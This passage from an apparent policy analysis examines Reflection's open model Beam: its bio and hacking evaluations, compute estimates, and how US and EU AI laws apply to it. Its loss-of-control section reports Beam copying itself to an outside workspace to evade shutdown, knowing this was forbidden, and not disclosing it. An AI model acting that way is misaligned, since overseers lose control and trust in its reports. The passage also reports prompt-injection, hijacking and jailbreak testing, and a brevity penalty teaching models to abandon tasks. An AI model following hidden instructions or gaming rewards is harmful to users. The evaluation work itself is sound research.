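| Disguising a DNA sequence from safety screening | 27.9 | 11th | 46.2 (Kimi K3) |

Beam's first place means little, because GLM-5.2 was 0.3 points behind on a test of 100 questions. On the chemistry part of the weapons-knowledge test WMDP, Beam scored 62.4 per cent, towards the bottom of a range from 58.6 to 78.2.

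Beam did worse on the two DNA tests, which required it to work as an agent. The screening test measures whether a model could get past the checks for dangerous sequences run by companies that make DNA to order. Beam's rank rose from 11th to 5th when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. The best-of-three rank may be more relevant because someone running a private copy can keep trying, although the test used only ten sequences.

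Refusals may also make Beam look less capable than some of its rivals. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate on World-Class Biology, where it ranked eighth, or sixth when Reflection excluded refusals. The other three knowledge tests counted refusals as wrong answers and didn't report them separately, so Beam could rank higher on those too if the comparison used copies of the models altered to stop refusing.

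#### A trial with beginners

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, with no help except the model. An expert then scored the plans.

Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help.

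The trial is too small to establish that. If Beam enabled one beginner in 20 to write a useful plan, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that nobody in a group of ten would succeed. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can suggest that Beam adds little to Kimi K3, but it can't show how much either model adds to textbooks and a search engine.

#### Hacking

To test hacking ability, Reflection used 50 of Irregular's private challenges, in which a model has to break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. The two best models solved 31. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges but failed the single expert one. Overall, it did better than every Western open model in the comparison and worse than the leading Chinese ones.

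Most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, so it's odd that Beam failed five of them but did so well on the hard ones. Refusals or problems with the software used to run Beam on the test could explain this, but Reflection doesn't give a cause. It does say that better software would probably raise Beam's score.

In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43 to 60 per cent across categories, but it completed none of the longer scenarios that require carrying out a whole operation. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled hackers limited help with narrow tasks, but that "in its tested form" it did not materially change the threat. This leaves open what a copy with extra training could do.

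#### Loss of control

To test for loss of control, an automated auditor ran each model through 16 scenarios, 20 times each. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight. In one scenario, though, it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could complete the job. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this wasn't allowed, and it never disclosed what it had done.

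Beam committed a clear violation in about 30 per cent of the runs that tested whether it would keep itself running without permission. All of those violations came from one of the three scenarios, so Beam probably committed one in most runs of that scenario. Several other models scored zero on that scenario because they didn't detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Reflection considers the risk Limited, partly because Beam seemed to be acting to finish its task rather than to preserve itself.

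The argument that Beam adds little risk because similar models already exist is weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A criminal can choose the most useful model available, so one more of similar ability doesn't help him much. But anyone using Beam can have an accident, whatever other models exist, so the number of accidents it adds depends on how many people use it and what they would have used instead.

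### Whether small additions stay small

Small increases from each release can add up. Suppose companies agree to release a model only if it is at most 3 per cent more capable than the best open model already available. Ten releases in a row that each reach this limit would make the best open model 34 per cent more capable without breaking the rule.

A company can avoid this by comparing every release with the models available on one fixed date, or by setting a limit on dangerous ability that doesn't depend on rivals. Tse and colleagues' rule takes the second approach, because it depends on whether the risk from an unrestricted copy is acceptable in itself. Beam made little use of the leeway that comparison with rivals gives, because it trailed the best open model on nearly every test. But the same comparison would allow Reflection's next model, which the company says will be larger, to be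 as dangerous as rivals' models are by then.

Open models also help people build other models. According to Axios, the American start-up Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of training its model Inkling. Other developers can use Beam in the same way, and some of the models they make may be more dangerous than Beam.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a paper in favour of open models, argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. That's true, but Beam's benefits, like its risks, should be compared with what was already available. If GLM-5.2 already gave attackers most of what Beam offers, it gave defenders most of it too. The main exception is defenders who can't use Chinese models, such as some government agencies, and Beam may help them considerably.

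### Whether a trusted model spreads further

Some of the Western customers that Capelouto and Gold describe can't or won't use Chinese models such as Kimi K3, so they could adopt Beam even though it is less capable.

Beam's origin probably won't attract many more criminals, who have little reason to care where a model was made, but it does expose more legitimate organisations to Beam's faults. A government office that had no AI agent before and now runs Beam on its email has a new way to leak documents. If the office previously used a closed model, it may lose the provider's monitoring.

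An office that switches to Beam from another open model could become more or less safe, depending on which model it replaces. In one of Reflection's tests, a simulated user spent up to 15 turns trying to get an agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud. Beam went along in 14.5 per cent of runs, compared with 37.0 per cent for Inkling and 47.0 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Several Chinese models did better than Beam, including GLM-5.3 at 9.8 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4.4 per cent.

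The models ranked in a similar order when Reflection hid instructions in material that an agent was reading. In one version of this test, Beam followed the hidden instructions 3.1 per cent of the time, Inkling 43.4 per cent and GLM-5.3 0.1 per cent. Adding a short warning to Beam's standing instructions cut its rate to 0.3 per cent. An American company that replaces Inkling with Beam probably reduces its risk, at least from attacks like these, while one that replaces GLM-5.3 with Beam may increase it slightly.

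### Whether cheaper use means more misuse

Reflection says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computing. If that makes Beam cheaper to run, someone with a fixed budget can use it more than GLM-5.2, for good or bad purposes.

The company estimated the amount of computing with a formula that Pogorelec describes, which multiplies twice the number of active weights by the average number of tokens the model generates. The number of weights is doubled because each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. If Beam answers a question in 10,000 tokens, the formula gives 2 × 23.4 billion × 10,000, or about 470 trillion operations. If GLM-5.2 needs 20,000 tokens, the formula gives 2 × 40 billion × 20,000, or 1,600 trillion, about 3.4 times as many.

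Part of the saving comes from Beam's design, because GLM-5.2 uses about 1.7 times as many weights per token. For the claimed three- to fourfold saving to hold, GLM-5.2 must also generate roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tokens. Reflection trained Beam to be brief by penalising unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that if the penalty is applied carelessly, the model learns to give up on the task, because that takes even fewer tokens.

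Artificial Analysis offered some early support for the claim. On the day of the announcement, while its tests were still under way, the firm posted that it expected Beam to be among the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict*, 2026).

Reflection calls the figure an approximate comparison, not a measured cost. Pogorelec notes that the formula omits prompt processing, the computation for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and the overhead of running the service. These omissions can matter a lot for agents, which process far more text than they generate. In one of Reflection's speed tests, based on recorded coding sessions, each request contained 80,000 to 100,000 input tokens. Software can reuse much of the computation from one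 request to the next, but the formula ignores the rest.

The estimate of Beam's added risk also depends on which rival it is compared with. Marshall notes that DeepSeek is missing from Reflection's chart of scores against tokens used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion weights for each token it writes, about a third fewer than Beam, and scores much higher on both coding tests. By Reflection's formula, it would have to write almost one and a half times as many tokens as Beam before it used more computing. Antonoglou says Beam compares favourably with it, but nobody can check that without the token counts. If DeepSeek's model needs about as little computing per task, Beam has added less to the scale of possible misuse than the comparison with GLM-5.2 suggests.

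Lower costs matter most for crimes that depend on repetition. Suppose a hacking agent using GLM-5.2 succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a criminal can afford 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, he has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If Beam had the same success rate and he could afford 3,500 attempts with it, his chance would be about 97 per cent. Extra attempts wouldn't help with a task that neither model can do.

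### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks after the model's release, compared one of Beam's closest rivals with other models. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, both overall and in hacking.

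CAISI used two main hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real faults in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the correction, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible steps it achieves, from triggering the fault to running any code it likes. CTF-Archive is drawn from 285 difficult challenges of the hidden-text kind that Irregular also uses. The scores are in per cent:

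| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not available | 32 (estimated) |

CAISI ran the closed models without their outside filters to measure their ability. It then combined these results with older tests by estimating an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, with the gap between the two determining the model's chance of success. Raising a model's score by 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would then have a chance of about 91 per cent. By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

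To test agent hijacking, CAISI put each model in a simulated office and hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, it chose from 31 publicly known attacks the one that worked best in practice scenarios, then used it in new ones. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept revising its attacks against each model, though only for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

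GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known tricks to get around its safeguards, but it never refused to build the attack in ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

#### What a similar comparison for Beam would need

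Beam could get different results from GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, even though the two models scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench. They already differ on Reflection's safety tests, where GLM-5.2 succeeded in every attempt at designing DNA fragments and Beam succeeded in 82.1 per cent. Beam's 3.1 per cent on hidden instructions is not comparable with GLM-5.2's zero, because Reflection used one fixed attack and CAISI chose the best of many. To compare the models, testers would have to run the same attacks on both, including attacks that adapt to each.

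Some of the tests should be private. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. Terminal-Bench is public, so Beam and its rivals could also look better on it than they would on unfamiliar work.

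The testers should run the weights themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers with no added filters, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. But it left the model's own refusals in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. A comparison of Beam's marginal risk would need to test altered copies as well. It should also include Meta's Muse Spark Open, because omitting it would make Beam's release look more important than it was.

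## Which laws and official tests reach Beam

The American state laws on advanced AI models almost certainly don't cover Beam, because Reflection used too little computing power to train it, not because its weights are open. The EU's AI Act does cover Beam. The Act's stricter duties begin at a tenth of the American computing threshold, and Beam is close to that level.

These thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can work this out before training starts, but can't know what the model can do until someone tests it. Training compute is a crude measure of ability, though, because two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they can do.

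### Estimating Beam's training compute

The usual estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, is six operations per active weight per token. About two process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the weight. For Beam, that gives 6 × 23.4 billion active weights × 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 25 billion chip-seconds. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip has a top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Real training runs are far slower because chips wait for data, for one another and, in reinforcement learning, for the programs the model is running.

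The table shows the estimated total for both stages, in units of 10^24 operations. In these units, the EU threshold is 10 and the US threshold is 100.

| Average share of top speed during reinforcement learning | Total, 16-bit | Total, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 9.7 | 16 |
| 20% | 16 | 29 |
| 40% | 29 | 54 |

Two checks suggest that the total is near the top of the table. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, so the chips ran at only about 9 per cent of their top 16-bit speed. If they were equally efficient during reinforcement learning, the total would be about 9 × 10^24. They may well have been less efficient, because a model writes its attempts one token at a time, which uses a chip inefficiently.

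The other check uses the 100 million attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes six more. If the average attempt ran to 100,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would have added 1.9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 5.2 × 10^24. Beam would cross the EU threshold if the average attempt ran to about 360,000 tokens. That's possible, since Beam can take in a million tokens at once, but it would be a very long average.

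A reasonable estimate is therefore 5 to 10 × 10^24 operations, which is probably below the EU threshold, but not by a safe margin. The simple formula leaves out some of the work, including attention over long texts and the training of the separate safety model. The estimate is far below the American threshold. Even in 4-bit arithmetic, which is about three times faster again on these chips, Reflection would have had to average a quarter of top speed for the whole four weeks to reach that threshold.

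### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the only one of the three main state laws that could have applied on the day Reflection released Beam. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Beam's training used at most a tenth of that.

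Later training of the same model would add to the count. Reflection has a reason to do more, since Pogorelec reports that Beam's scores were still climbing when the reinforcement learning ended. But Reflection would need about 16 more runs the size of the pretraining run to reach 10^26, which would take more than a year on the same chips at the same speed. A larger successor trained from scratch could reach 10^26 sooner.

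The law has two levels of duty. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases the model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also not mislead people about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

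A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved in them.

Reflection is almost certainly not large in this sense. It hadn't released a model in 2025, and Marshall reports that its own Beam service was still free when the weights came out. But FutureSearch estimates that Reflection pays roughly $150 million a month to rent computing at one SpaceX site, so four months' rent there exceeds the law's annual revenue threshold.

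A takeover could also change the company's status, because its affiliates' revenue counts along with its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares its owner. If Nvidia bought Reflection, Nvidia's revenue would count, and Reflection would face the full set of duties with its first model above 10^26 operations. Turing Post notes that the talks reported in October had not led to a completed deal.

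#### How the law treats open weights

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and Beam's release on Hugging Face fits that definition. If Beam had been large enough for the law to apply, Reflection would have had the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

Some of those duties fit open models badly. One kind of critical safety incident that developers must report is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, that leads to death or injury. This would cover a case in which thieves altered a stolen closed frontier model and injured one person with it. The same injury from an altered Beam wouldn't fit that definition, because Apache 2.0 authorises anyone to modify the model. It could still count as loss of control or as a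 catastrophe, though a catastrophe requires far more harm.

SB 53 also treats marginal risk differently than Reflection does. Under the law, a developer may disregard dangerous information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. Information available only from another model, such as GLM-5.2, doesn't qualify. Reflection rated Beam's risk as Limited largely by comparing it with other open models, and that comparison wouldn't be enough under SB 53 for this kind of information.

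A large developer has to publish its risk summaries before or at the same time as the model, so the deadline for Beam would have been 16 October. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is dated November, but Reflection also refers to a separate safety report that may have come out earlier.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. Beam meets that condition because Reflection has its headquarters in New York City. But the Act uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, counted in the same way, so it does not cover Beam either.

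If Reflection's next model crosses the threshold, New York's rules will be somewhat stricter than California's. The text on the New York State Legislature's site gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. Those that are privately held must list every owner of 5 per cent or more, which in Reflection's case might include Nvidia. The exceptions cover university research and Empire AI, a public research consortium, but not open-weight models.

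New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would have duties but wouldn't face those fines.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers replaced the Act's computing-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. The revenue test favors companies like Reflection, which spend heavily on computing but have little to sell yet.

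Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Reflection isn't a large frontier developer under California's or New York's definition, so the audit requirement won't apply to it either unless Illinois sets a much lower threshold.

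### The EU AI Act

The EU takes the opposite approach to the American states. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers nearly every general-purpose model and then gives open ones an exemption. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that make their models available there. Beam is a general-purpose model that anyone in Europe can download, so Reflection has duties under the Act whatever its revenue.

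A developer of such a model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Act drops the first two requirements for a model with a free and open-source licence, as long as the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Apache 2.0 is such a licence, so Reflection should still need the copyright policy and the training summary. It is not established whether Reflection has published a summary in the EU's format.

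The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. That total includes compute used to improve the model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so Reflection's 100 million practice attempts probably count. A developer over the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by red-teaming), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

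A modest error in the estimate could therefore determine whether Reflection has to produce two documents or run a full programme of risk management. The company seems to have prepared for the stricter rules. The "systemic risk" evaluations in its job advertisement cover the same risks that the EU's voluntary code of practice tells developers to examine. This doesn't prove that Reflection considers Beam to be over the threshold, since it may just want to be ready for its next model.

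### Two ways of being hard to regulate

Olson wrote that open models can be harder to regulate. He could have meant that a law may not cover the developer, or that it may cover the developer but have no effect on people who already have the weights.

In the United States, Beam falls outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act because of their compute and revenue thresholds, not because its weights are open. A closed model with the same training compute, from a company with the same revenue, would also fall outside both laws. Legislators could bring Beam under these laws by lowering the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that contain that state's thresholds.

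The EU's AI Act illustrates the second difficulty. It lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Reflection could take Beam off Hugging Face, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

Incident reporting has the same weakness. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and a developer that can't see how people use private copies of its model will discover fewer incidents. Reflection would comply with the law by reporting every incident it knew about, even if it knew about almost none.

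The laws also don't reach most people who alter a model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a person who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute doesn't become one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies a model should take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

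Removing a safeguard takes far less compute than that. Fine-tuning Beam on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, would take about 4 × 10^19 operations. A third of the compute for Beam's pretraining alone is more than 25,000 times as much. The rule makes sense for its main purpose, which is to spare people who make small changes, such as a dentist who adapts Beam to write appointment letters, from a developer's paperwork. But it also means that the person most likely to make Beam dangerous has no duties under this part of the Act.

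A lower compute threshold would cover Reflection but not later users of the model. Covering them would require a different kind of rule, such as duties for hosting providers or for sites that distribute altered models.

### Voluntary commitments and official tests

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, a week before Reflection announced Beam, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The first deadlines were announced on 3 December, when, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

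Reflection isn't among the six, although its best-known investor and one of its main suppliers of computing are. Its size is a likelier reason than its open weights, because Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models too. Nvidia owns part of Reflection, but that doesn't bind Reflection to Nvidia's commitments.

The government has a separate set of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration had settled the details by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The tests are for the most advanced American models, and the White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss them. Beam trails those companies' models, so it may not qualify.

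Outsiders can't check where the White House's testing framework draws the line. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

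#### Whether CAISI tested Beam

CAISI, now called CAISSI, would be the obvious body to examine Beam. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and looks for demonstrable risks in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

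CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government test their models before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), which reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, reported that five developers gave CAISI early access and noted that no one had specified whether a bad result could block a launch.

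There is no public sign that CAISI has tested Beam. In late November, NIST's page for the centre listed no assessment of the model. CAISI publishes only some of its evaluations, so it could have tested Beam privately.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download the files like anyone else. It did this with GLM-5.2, which it assessed in about three weeks. More than five weeks after Beam's release, NIST's page still listed no assessment of it. CAISI may have given Beam lower priority because it is an American model that trails GLM-5.2 on most coding tests. CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems, and it has published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

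If CAISI tests Beam, readers will have to consider how independent the centre is. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI's staff, who officially belong to the Commerce Department, had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. The administration wants American open models to succeed, and two of its departments have agreed to use Reflection's. This is a good reason for CAISI to publish its methods and scores in full, as it did for GLM-5.2, though it is not evidence that anyone has interfered with a result.

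### The government as a customer

Reflection has been in contact with Washington for other reasons. In the talks before the launch, it also explained its "AI factory", a product that would let institutions build their own AI systems from Reflection's models and their own data. Olson's sources didn't name the people Reflection met or suggest that it was asking for approval, which no federal law required.

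The May 2026 agreements with the Departments of Energy and War that Forlini reported give the government more leverage than those conversations. The War Department agreement concerns classified networks, and Reflection was one of seven companies with such a deal, according to Machine Herald. Both agreements came almost five months before Beam was announced, so neither department can have based its decision on tests of the finished model.

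A customer can ask Reflection for things that no AI law requires. The Department of War could insist on seeing the full red-teaming results, run its own tests on an isolated network, and refuse an update until it had checked it. The terms of the agreements are not public, so it isn't known whether the department has done any of this.

CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. NIST says this work supports USAi, a federal platform where government staff can use AI models. If Reflection wanted Beam on that platform, the model might first need an official evaluation.

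Purchasing rules protect the buyer far better than they protect everyone else. A department that finds a fault in Beam can have its own copy corrected, but the public benefits only if the department tells Reflection, Reflection publishes a better version, and people install it. If the work is classified, the department may find it difficult to tell Reflection about the fault.

### Whether open developers should have lighter duties

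The usual argument for lighter duties is the burden of compliance. SB 53 states that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Reflection had around 230 staff this autumn, according to FutureSearch, so a duty that would occupy ten people at Google would take up a noticeable share of its workforce. Separate rules in each state add to the burden. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley, point out that New York's reporting deadline differs from California's and that another state standard is in tension with the Trump administration's policy.

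Supporters also argue that restrictions would weaken the government's own supply of AI. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that open models could help the US military by giving it more suppliers, better cybersecurity and systems it can maintain itself. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and calls for further studies to measure the effects. It is mainly concerned with limits on releasing open models, which would harm a company like Reflection much more than having to publish test results.

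Another argument is fairness. Reflection can't control what strangers do with Beam, and a law that held it responsible for every altered copy would amount to a ban on open weights. Some of the paperwork is also redundant, because a company building on Beam can examine the files itself and has less need for a document from Reflection describing the model.

However, an open release cannot be undone, so only duties that apply before release are sure to affect every copy. This is a reason to require more of open developers before release, even if the law requires less of them afterwards.

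Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the reach of an open-weight model. A closed developer usually earns more as it gains customers, but Reflection gives Beam away, so millions of people could use it while the company earns almost nothing. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

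The cost argument is also weaker for some duties than for others. SB 53's basic report has seven items, including the developer's website and the languages the model supports, and a model card that contains them can serve as the report. Reflection has already published about 150 pages on Beam, so a duty like this would cost it very little. Annual audits would cost more, and a start-up could reasonably ask for relief from them.

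The EU's arrangement handles this better than the American one. It excuses open developers from producing documents that their users mostly don't need, and withdraws the exemption when a model becomes powerful enough for a mistake to be serious. Its weakness is that it uses training compute to decide when that happens. Beam's biology scores and hacking ability are better evidence of the danger than whether Reflection's chips averaged 5 or 15 per cent of their top speed. A rule based on tests of an altered copy before release would measure that danger directly.
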